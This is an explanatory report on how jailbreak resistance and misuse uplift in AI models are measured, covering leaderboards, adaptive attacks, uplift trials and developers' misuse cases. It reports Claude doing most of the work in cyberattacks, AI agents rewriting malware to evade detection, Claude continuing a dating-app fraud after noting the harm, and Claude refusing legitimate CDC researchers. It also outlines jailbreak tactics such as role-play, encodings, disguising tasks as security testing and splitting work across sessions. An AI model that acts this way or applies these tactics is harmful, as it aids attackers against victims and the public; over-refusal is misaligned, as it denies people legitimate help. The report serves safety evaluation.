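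That error matters because FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak is a 75% success rate. If a technique got a harmful answer every time but the grader missed 23.6% of them, its measured success rate would be 76%, barely enough to qualify. In biology, where the grader missed 33%, the measured rate would be 67% and the same technique wouldn't qualify. Strong jailbreaks may produce fuller answers that the grader misses less often, and FAR.AI did find ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, finding none in biology is weaker evidence of resistance than finding none in cybersecurity, where the grader missed only 11%.

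Graders also disagree with each other. Franco had five models from different companies judge every apparent success. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20% of these answers harmful, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% harmful. Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four of the five agreed. Under that rule, the newer Claude Fable 5.1 was the least resistant of the three Anthropic models, with a success rate of 8.2% against 5.8% for Opus 4.8. If one vote had been enough, Opus 4.8 would have been the least resistant, at 10.4% against 9.9% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 was the most resistant under every rule.

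The panel substantially changed some results. In one set of attacks on Opus 4.8, it confirmed only 15.5% of the successes that the first grader had reported, so the first grader alone would have overstated the success rate more than sixfold. However, the panel never saw answers that the first grader had marked as failures, so it could not correct any successes wrongly marked that way.

The opening of an answer can mislead even careful graders. Franco read a sample of confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth of the answers began with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied the harmful material. A grader who read only the first lines would have marked those answers as safe.

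Neither Franco nor Timm and colleagues checked whether the instructions in an answer would work. Their success rates measure how willing a model is to answer and how useful its answer looks. This is better than measuring refusals alone, but it doesn't establish uplift.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test uses a list of attacks that the testers chose in advance. Let s(a) be the share of harmful requests that attack a unlocks, and A the list of attacks. The most damaging result the test can produce is

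S_fixed = max s(a), over all a in A

A real attacker can read a refusal, change the prompt and try again, so he isn't limited to A. If B is the much larger set of prompts he might eventually write, including everything in A, the best he could do is

S_adaptive = max s(a), over all a in B

This is at least S_fixed, and it may be far higher if the developer has trained the model against the attacks in A. A fixed test can therefore prove that a model is weak but not that it is strong.

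Franco found a large gap between the results of fixed disguises, such as encodings and standard role-play, and those of attacks in which another AI model wrote each prompt. In some of these attacks, the attacking model also revised its prompts after seeing the answers.

| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, no revision | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
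| Repeated revision of a prompt | 7.7% | 4.7% (partial test) | Not tested |
| Search through many versions of a prompt | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

Fable 5 is easier to break than its near-perfect results against fixed disguises suggest. But comparing those results with the results for adaptive searches exaggerates the benefit of adapting, because one search can send the model many prompts and Franco counts it as a single attempt. Just over half of the successful searches against both Fable models also succeeded at the first of three steps, when the attacking model had little feedback, so writing a fresh prompt for each request may matter as much as revising it.

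The results for Fable 5.1 suggest that safeguards can get worse from one version to the next. A single persuasive rewording worked on it about 18 times as often as on Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which might explain some of the difference, and he trusts the direction of the change more than its size. Fable 5.1 also improved in some areas. On requests that endangered children, for example, the success rate of the search attack fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

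Fable 5 returned some text in response to 56% of the attacks, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the attacks that got a reply, the search succeeded about 10% of the time on both models. Franco concludes that Fable 5's lead on this attack mostly reflects how often it returned nothing. The overall success rate is still the better measure for misuse, because an attacker gains nothing from an empty reply.

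### Hours of expert work

UK AISI measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. They can change tactics whenever a model refuses, so this measure includes the adaptive attacks that fixed tests leave out. The result is the time an attacker spends, so it is also easier to relate to the delay that a safeguard causes.

The jailbreak that took the institute ten minutes and the one that took more than seven hours both targeted biological misuse, and they worked about equally well. The institute says that, across all its tests, its universal jailbreaks reliably produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The better defences delayed the attackers but didn't noticeably reduce what they eventually got.

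The improvement varied widely between developers and topics. Davies says that his team needed about 30 minutes to break one developer's latest model and about five hours to break another's. On a single model, the gap between biological misuse and other topics was even wider, because developers aim their extra filters at particular subjects. Even within a protected subject, UK AISI found that models sometimes answered harmful requests without any jailbreak.

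UK AISI has also measured the weak link between capability and resistance. Models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accounted for about a tenth of the variation in their resistance in the public contest that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan (R² = 0.097, a correlation of roughly 0.31).

Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". It is rough partly because it usually rests on a single discovery. If jailbreaks turn up at random at a constant average rate, a team that finds its first after seven hours can say with 95% confidence only that the average time to find one is between about 2 and 280 hours. Real searches are less random than this because specialists build on what they know, but luck still affects how long they take.

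The time an attack takes also depends on the attacker's skill. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop the attack that took its own staff seven hours. Its specialists also get better with practice, so a model could seem less resistant in a later test without having changed. The institute automated part of the work in early 2026, so expert hours are probably a worse measure of the effort behind an attack than they used to be.

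### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard measures resistance by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues began with 67 known techniques, such as role-play, encodings and false claims of authority. They took most of the ideas from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote new versions because developers often block prompts that have circulated widely. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

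The tests used 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 in each domain. Half were technical requests with little legitimate use however they were phrased, and the other half had a plainly harmful purpose.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least four moved on to another 24 requests, and those that worked on at least half of the 24 moved on to the full set. The screening should have lost few strong attacks, since an attack with a 75% chance of working on each request would pass the first stage about 97% of the time.

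The average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search is roughly

C ≈ c / q

where c is the cost of testing one combination and q is the share of combinations that turn out to be universal. (FAR.AI also corrects for attacks that are nearly duplicates.) For SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations were universal, or about 1 in 16.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert choices | Average cost by random search |
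|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000, if one exists |

Combinations chosen by a red-teamer with some experience worked much better than random ones. They were universal 77% of the time against Grok 4.5 and 46% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the red-teamer hadn't tailored them to either model. They mostly exploited the same weak points as the random combinations.

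The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit, not a price at which anyone broke these models. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share of working combinations is probably below 0.3%, since (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. An attacker searching the same way would then need to test more than 330 combinations on average. The search might also never succeed, because the set may contain no universal jailbreak for these models.

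This limit applies only to the attacks in FAR.AI's collection. The researchers left out methods that revise an attack in response to the model's answers, which they consider particularly effective against well-defended models but too expensive to run at this scale. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol mean that the cheapest known approaches failed, but a specialist might still succeed.

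The dollar figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are more useful for comparing models than as real prices. They also depend partly on API prices, so a model that costs more to query will look somewhat harder to break. The tests measured whether a model complied, not whether its developer would ban the account, so a real attacker might face further costs.

Finding an attack on Grok 4.5 that is universal in at least one domain cost $58 on average. The cheapest domain was cybersecurity, at $24. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates this result in its claim that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain tested. The attacks from random search tended to work in only one domain, and even the expert's choices included no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

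Results still differ widely between developers. The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks in this test, so the newest models' results weren't just luck. Both companies had spent more than a year improving layered defences. Grok 4.5 did better than Grok 4.3 in biology, but had at least as many universal jailbreaks in the other four domains.

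Timm and colleagues turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must use "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" so that no easily found combination of the listed techniques reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. They argue this is achievable because other developers already use the necessary defences in their products. Failure is therefore hard to excuse, but a pass is much less informative, especially if developers start training against this particular list. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change.

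### Conversations over several messages

The leaderboard allowed an attack to include a follow-up message, but the testers wrote it in advance, so they could not adapt it to the chatbot's reply as a user normally would. Cisco, a networking and security company, compared attacks in a single message with attacks spread over a conversation and found that results from one did not reliably predict results from the other.

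The attack success rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% with one message to 24.7% with several. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro it rose from 18.1% to 73.4%, but for Amazon's Nova Lite it fell by 35 percentage points. The rate rose or fell by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 models. Single-message tests could therefore rank the models in the wrong order as well as understate the risk.

A model's settings can affect its resistance as much as the choice of model does. Cisco found that turning on reasoning cut the success rate of jailbreak conversations with Grok 4.1 Fast by 45 percentage points. Timm and colleagues also found that more reasoning generally made models harder to jailbreak, so they ran most of their tests at or near the highest setting. An attacker who can choose a lower setting might succeed more often than the leaderboard suggests.

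In July 2026, Cisco reported that its researchers had got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five messages. They obtained information about biological weapons by gradually steering the conversation, with success rates as high as 88% (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*). "Information about biological weapons" could mean anything from history to laboratory instructions, so this is strong evidence that conversations can weaken refusals but weaker evidence that the answers would help an attacker. The same article reports that Claude had blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, so a model that a patient attacker can manipulate can still refuse people with an urgent and legitimate reason to ask.

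### Tests before and after release

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI retested GPT-6 Astra on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and then ran new automated attacks. New attacks are needed to find unknown weaknesses, because retesting only shows whether old ones have returned.

Outside testers can learn more if the developer lets them switch off some of the safeguards. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several versions of OpenAI's newest model. With all the safeguards on, the model refused every request in a test about evading biosecurity screening. With the separate biology classifiers off, an early version rarely refused, which meant its own refusal training provided little protection on this task. Earlier models, such as GPT-6 Astra, hadn't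 shown this problem.

Tests of the finished product alone would not have revealed the problem, because the classifiers were still catching the requests. But the model had lost a layer of defence, so an attacker who got past the classifiers would have met little further resistance. SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers, and released the model on 17 November.

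The case is encouraging, but it also shows why anyone reporting that "the model refused" needs to explain which safeguards were on. Tests with every safeguard active show what an ordinary user will face, while testing each one separately gives a better idea of what will happen when one fails.

A score from launch day can also go out of date. Developers change their filters after release, and a model can respond differently to the same prompt on different days. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a benchmark of 542 biology prompts that the organisation now runs regularly. Experts sorted the prompts into topics that models should refuse to discuss with anyone, discuss only with verified researchers, or discuss with everyone.

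Over a month from early October 2026, most models' scores barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. That is a large improvement for honest users, and anyone who relied on the older score would have thought the model much more restrictive than it was. Regular testing could also reveal a safeguard that had weakened.

### The newest models

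By late 2026, a single attack rarely worked on the best-defended models, though resistance still varied widely between developers. Gray Swan tests models with single messages and conversations that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, and keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. These are its results for three models released in November.

| Model | Chance that one chemical attack succeeds | Chance that one biological attack succeeds |
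|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, someone asking about chemical weapons would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. Either might take an evening, unless the developer noticed and banned the account. One success also falls far short of a universal jailbreak. Success rates varied more in a Gray Swan contest that ended on 27 November, from 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest.

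A developer's position can change quickly. In August, the security company F5 (2026) ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last, which agrees with FAR.AI's results. A later edition, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranked Grok 4.7 third and Fable 5.1 seventh. F5 uses a different test, so this doesn't prove that Grok 4.7 would pass FAR.AI's, but it is a reason not to apply a July score to a model released later. The small Claude Haiku 5.5 ranked second in the later edition, ahead of several larger models, which again suggests that resistance depends heavily on the work a developer puts into it.

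### Why results conflict

Davies complains that outsiders struggle to follow the subject. On social media, people show models producing harmful text within hours of a release, while company papers make the same models look very hard to break. Both are often accurate, because the people posting choose whichever topic is easiest and the companies report on the few topics they have defended most.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but Franco got harmful answers to 5% of his requests by searching through versions of a prompt. FAR.AI used fixed attacks and tested only weapons and cyberattacks, where Fable 5 has its strictest filters, while Franco used adaptive attacks and included many subjects without such filters. Fable 5 was particularly weak on misinformation, where the two attacks he ran on every model succeeded 21.7% of the time, but it gave almost no harmful answers on cybersecurity.

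The difference between the two sets of results for Opus 4.8 is harder to explain by topic. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in cybersecurity, while Franco got harmful answers to 18.5% of his cybersecurity requests by repeatedly revising the prompt. But he tailored each prompt to a single request, and his results don't show whether a prompt that worked for one would have worked for others. His successes may all have been narrow jailbreaks, which could be enough for someone who wanted one piece of malware but not for a longer project.

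## How much does a successful jailbreak help someone cause harm?

A jailbroken model can give a detailed, forbidden answer that doesn't help a criminal, because the instructions are wrong or he can't follow them. Most jailbreak tests don't show whether an answer would help, because their graders check how useful it looks rather than whether it works. Better evidence comes from trials that compare how people do on a difficult task with and without a model, and from developers' reports on the misusers they have caught.

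### Compared with what?

If someone has a probability p₁ of completing a harmful task with a model and p₀ without it, the uplift is p₁ − p₀. Researchers often report the ratio p₁/p₀ instead, which can rank cases differently. Per thousand attempts, a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 triples the chance of success but adds only two successes, whereas a rise from 50% to 75% multiplies the chance by only 1.5 but adds 250 successes.

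The value of p₀ depends on what else the person could use. Anyone can read textbooks, search the web, download free programs that scan for known software flaws, or ask a different chatbot. The Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026 might have greatly helped someone with no other tools, but it added almost nothing to what weaker models could already do.

Most trials compare a model with the internet alone, which shows how much AI adds overall. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that instead compared the company's new open-weight model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an open model that was already available. The trial found no material uplift. This comparison is sensible for deciding whether one more release makes things worse, but it can miss a gradual rise in how much help models give. If each new model were 10% more helpful than the last, seven releases would nearly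 double the help available, even though no single release would look alarming.

### Ten steps in a row

Harmful projects often have many steps, and a mistake in one can ruin the rest. Suppose a project has ten necessary steps, and a novice blindly follows a model's answer for each. If each answer independently has a 90% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), even though 90% would be a very good score on most tests. If each has a 99% chance, all ten will be right about 90% of the time.

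People who know the subject can catch some of the mistakes. If a is the model's accuracy and c the share of its errors that the user notices and corrects, the chance of getting all ten steps right is

P = (1 − (1 − a)(1 − c))¹⁰

With a model that is 90% accurate, a user who catches half the errors has a 60% chance of success, and one who catches nine in ten has a 90% chance. The second user does as well as a novice with a model that is 99% accurate. The same jailbreak can therefore help a trained biologist much more than an amateur, at least on the steps where the biologist needs help.

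### The jailbreak tax

Jailbreaking can itself make a model less accurate. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Few people can safely check answers to real weapons questions, so the researchers used school mathematics and multiple-choice biology. They instructed or trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse these subjects, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers.

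The test of Claude 3.5 Haiku relied on the model's existing refusal training. Maths problems were reworded to be about counting bombs, and the model refused most of them. To make sure that the odd wording didn't confuse the model, the test included only problems it could solve when the bombs were replaced with unicorns.

The tax is the share of the model's accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

tax = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without safeguards

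The second figure counts only questions the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. If a model normally gets 90% right and gets 45% right when jailbroken, the tax is 50%.

Some of the eight attacks caused almost no loss of accuracy, while others cut accuracy on maths by as much as 92%. Attacks with similar success rates could reduce accuracy by very different amounts. The largest losses came from attacks in which another AI model rewrote the prompt, even though it had been told to leave the question itself alone. In 2025, a developer could find this somewhat reassuring, since an attacker who got past the refusals might end up with a much worse model.

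The strongest models now keep most of their capabilities when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost only 7.7%. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mostly tested recall. In an early test on an agent's task, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40%, so jailbreaks may still weaken models substantially on long pieces of work.

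Even a small jailbreak tax, or loss of accuracy, matters over ten steps. If an unrestricted model is right 95% of the time at each step, a novice relying on it would get all ten right in 60% of cases. A tax of 7.7% lowers the accuracy at each step to about 88% and the chance of getting all ten right to 27%. But that assumes the attacker uses an average jailbreak. The strongest one tested reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%, which would leave the chance at 49%. Zhu and colleagues sensibly advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe.

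### Trials with plans and questions

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic tested how much its models could help someone plan to acquire a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans on how well they covered the key steps.

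*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reports that Opus 4 raised plan scores by a factor of 2.53 and the less capable Sonnet 4 by 1.70. Two trials from 2024, one with 15 small teams and one with 30 experts, had found no significant uplift. Better models may explain part of the change, but the trials also had different designs. With so few people in each group, one unusually good or bad plan could shift the result considerably. A score 2.5 times as high does not make a plan 2.5 times as likely to work, because one critical mistake is enough to make it fail.

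UK AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the chance of success increased by a factor smaller than 4.7. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have. If 50% had, about 82% of the AI group would have. Either increase would be large, but it would apply to writing a protocol rather than carrying it out.

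In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 4.16. Experts had answered four of the question sets without AI, and the novices with AI did better than them on three. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices sometimes ignored good advice or didn't know what to ask.

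AI gave no advantage on one of the eight sets of tasks, where the internet group scored 58% and the AI group scored 53%. The researchers had given both groups the scientific paper that described the method for these tasks, and they think this removed the difficulty of finding it. If so, part of AI's advantage elsewhere came from finding information that was already public. This is weak evidence, because some models refused to help with these tasks and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

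Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. That conclusion goes too far, because some of these participants may never have triggered a safeguard. Many of the questions came from ordinary science tests that a filter would have little reason to block. The models also date from mid-2025 or earlier, before developers made many of the improvements to their filters.

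### Trials in the laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that this did not settle whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in the largest laboratory trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked on their own in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were told what to achieve but not how. The AI models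 came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers, so the group using them was roughly in the position of an attacker who had already got past such filters.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

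The partial results mostly favoured AI. In the task of growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the stage. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly hindered novices or helped them considerably, but it almost certainly didn't turn them into experts.

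Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. By contrast, UK AISI reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. The institute has published few details of those studies, and the result may be because keener participants asked more questions and also worked harder.

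### Bad hands or bad advice?

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, only partly explained the novices' disappointing laboratory results. With colleagues from SecureBio and RAND, they went back to the chat logs and laboratory notebooks from the 153-person trial. They concentrated on one task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list before joining them in the laboratory. Choosing the pieces needed no manual skill.

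Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for this task, the original study counted 56 as having requested the right ones. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 but only 21% of the 56. The 29 may have been more capable in the laboratory than the others, so better advice might not have raised the others' success rate to 41%.

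Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, especially when questions were poorly written, and that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about current models. In the ten-step example, correcting bad advice is like raising accuracy from 90% towards 99%, which makes a large difference even if the person's laboratory skills stay the same.

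Some of the same researchers doubt that attackers' inexperience protects the public. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on their years of laboratory work to argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills. The trial partly supports them, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher. But very few people in either group finished the whole sequence, and the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

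### Experts and newer models

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a jailbreak than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. There is little evidence from trials about people with this training, especially in the laboratory.

Anthropic has tested how much its models help people write a difficult virology protocol. *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that participants' protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. This is a clear improvement, but nobody produced a complete protocol. A single critical failure can be enough to stop a project, so the improvement may not have raised the chance of success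 by much.

In its safety report on Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the company's threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but called this much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This judgement does not come from a trial with such attackers, but it makes the null result of summer 2025 a poor guide to how much jailbreaking the best models would now help an attacker.

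### Cyberattacks that developers have caught

Cyber misuse leaves better evidence than biological misuse because a developer can watch an agent carry out the attack. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group, most likely Chinese and state-sponsored, had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The group bypassed the safeguards by presenting the work as legitimate security testing and dividing it into tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made the main decisions. Claude also reported finding passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic noticed the activity in September 2025, investigated for ten days and banned the accounts.

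Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and says attackers of every kind have since adopted this way of working. In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Claude helped build the group's phishing sites, ran commands on victims' systems and sorted stolen data. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it evaded detection. Anthropic says its investigators found the operation, but doesn't say what first alerted them or how the group got Claude to comply.

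Here, AI helped attackers mainly by making them faster. Spies and criminals could already write malware and steal passwords, but rewriting malware each time it was detected used to take skilled staff. In another case, criminals stole an AI access key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations without paying for the model.

### Weapons and biology

A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group got others through by hiding their purpose and dividing the work between sessions. It used several copies of Claude in place of a team of programmers. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. Anthropic found the group through an internal investigation and banned its accounts, but by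 then the group had built simulation software that worked without Claude.

In the same report, Anthropic described five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. It did not claim that the scientists intended harm. In all five cases, the scientists had evaded its ban on users in certain countries.

| Research | Did the safeguards stop it? | What Claude contributed |
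|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus more dangerous | A classifier blocked the grant application | Later, editing of research write-ups |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Only on the stronger models | Planning, data analysis and writing on two weaker models |
| How smallpox-like viruses evade the immune system | No, as the stated aim was to weaken the virus | A full draft of a grant application in about an hour |
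| Animal venoms, for new medicines | Mostly not, by design | A database and software for designing new molecules |
| Redesigning toxins | Mostly not, by design | Computer modelling and progress reports |

The classifiers seem to have worked as intended in the first two cases. In the bird flu case, they limited the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic judged the help from those models to be limited and mostly clerical. In the chikungunya case, the blocked application also led Anthropic to investigate. It found a platform that resold access to Claude to dozens of life scientists and forwarded requests to another company's model when Claude refused them. Anthropic banned the operator, who returned within days. Anthropic says much less about how it first noticed the other four cases.

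Improving jailbreak resistance would help less in the last three cases, because the researchers didn't need a jailbreak. The classifiers were meant to keep novices away from known weapons of mass destruction, but these were trained scientists whose work could equally lead to medicines. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer these abilities only through its programmes for vetted users.

### When ordinary answers are enough

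Some misuse consists entirely of requests that no reasonable filter would block. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to find suppliers and write letters that concealed the real buyers of equipment with military uses. Anthropic says each request looked mundane on its own. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports another case, in which an actor linked to Iran used Claude to produce targeting recommendations against US naval forces. Claude's contribution was to collect and analyse data that anyone could access.

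A Chinese company that ran more than 20 dating apps used Claude to play customers' matches. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas talking to at least 25,000 real people, who believed they were talking to humans. The company's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every conversation that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but continued anyway. Stronger refusal training might have helped in those conversations. In the others, the fraud was visible only in how the company advertised and charged for the service.

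### What developers can't see

Developers' reports show that some kinds of misuse happen, but they can't show how common they are. If M is the number of misuse operations on a service and d the share that the developer detects, the number it finds is

K = d × M

A developer knows only how many misuse operations it detected, not how many took place. If it detected 20, that could be all of them or 1% of 2,000. If it detects 40 the next year, misuse may have doubled, or the developer may have become twice as good at detecting it.

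The cases a developer finds are also unlikely to be typical of those it misses. Careless attackers are easier to catch, and Anthropic observes that open malicious intent usually indicates a less sophisticated user. Anthropic also selects which cases to publish, and says it chose those in its September report because they were notable and new. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) discusses a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity, 67.3% of which had used AI to write malware or similar tools. The share among all criminals who use AI may be lower, because writing malware may be much easier to detect than asking for help with a convincing email.

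A developer also sees only its own part of an operation. It doesn't know what a user does after closing the chat, whether he moves to a competitor, or what he asks a model running on his own computer. Some customers' privacy terms prevent it from keeping their conversations. Anthropic reported no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos during the period its report covers. The models' strict safeguards may have kept attackers away, but the models had been on the market for only a few months, and a successful attacker would have tried to avoid detection.

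Deliberate tests could help to estimate d. If a developer paid red-teamers to carry out 100 realistic misuse operations without telling its investigators, and the investigators found 30, that would suggest they miss most operations of that kind. The result would be little evidence of how often they detect a state intelligence service that behaves differently from the red-teamers, and it wouldn't show how many of the undetected operations caused any harm.

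## When should a jailbreak take a model off the market?

Developers usually respond to a jailbreak by changing a filter or banning an account, and other users can keep using the model. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 for all customers three days after launch, along with its less restricted version, Mythos 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had never before explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. The jailbreak behind the order was narrow, and people still disagree about whether it was dangerous.

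### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The company says the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped it attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before. A source close to Anthropic told the news site Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that the government did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

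That week, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities by rewording a request it had refused, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding on a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because AI-driven attacks might threaten the financial system. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all leading models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

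Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" it did not explain.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived shortly after 5 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad. US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

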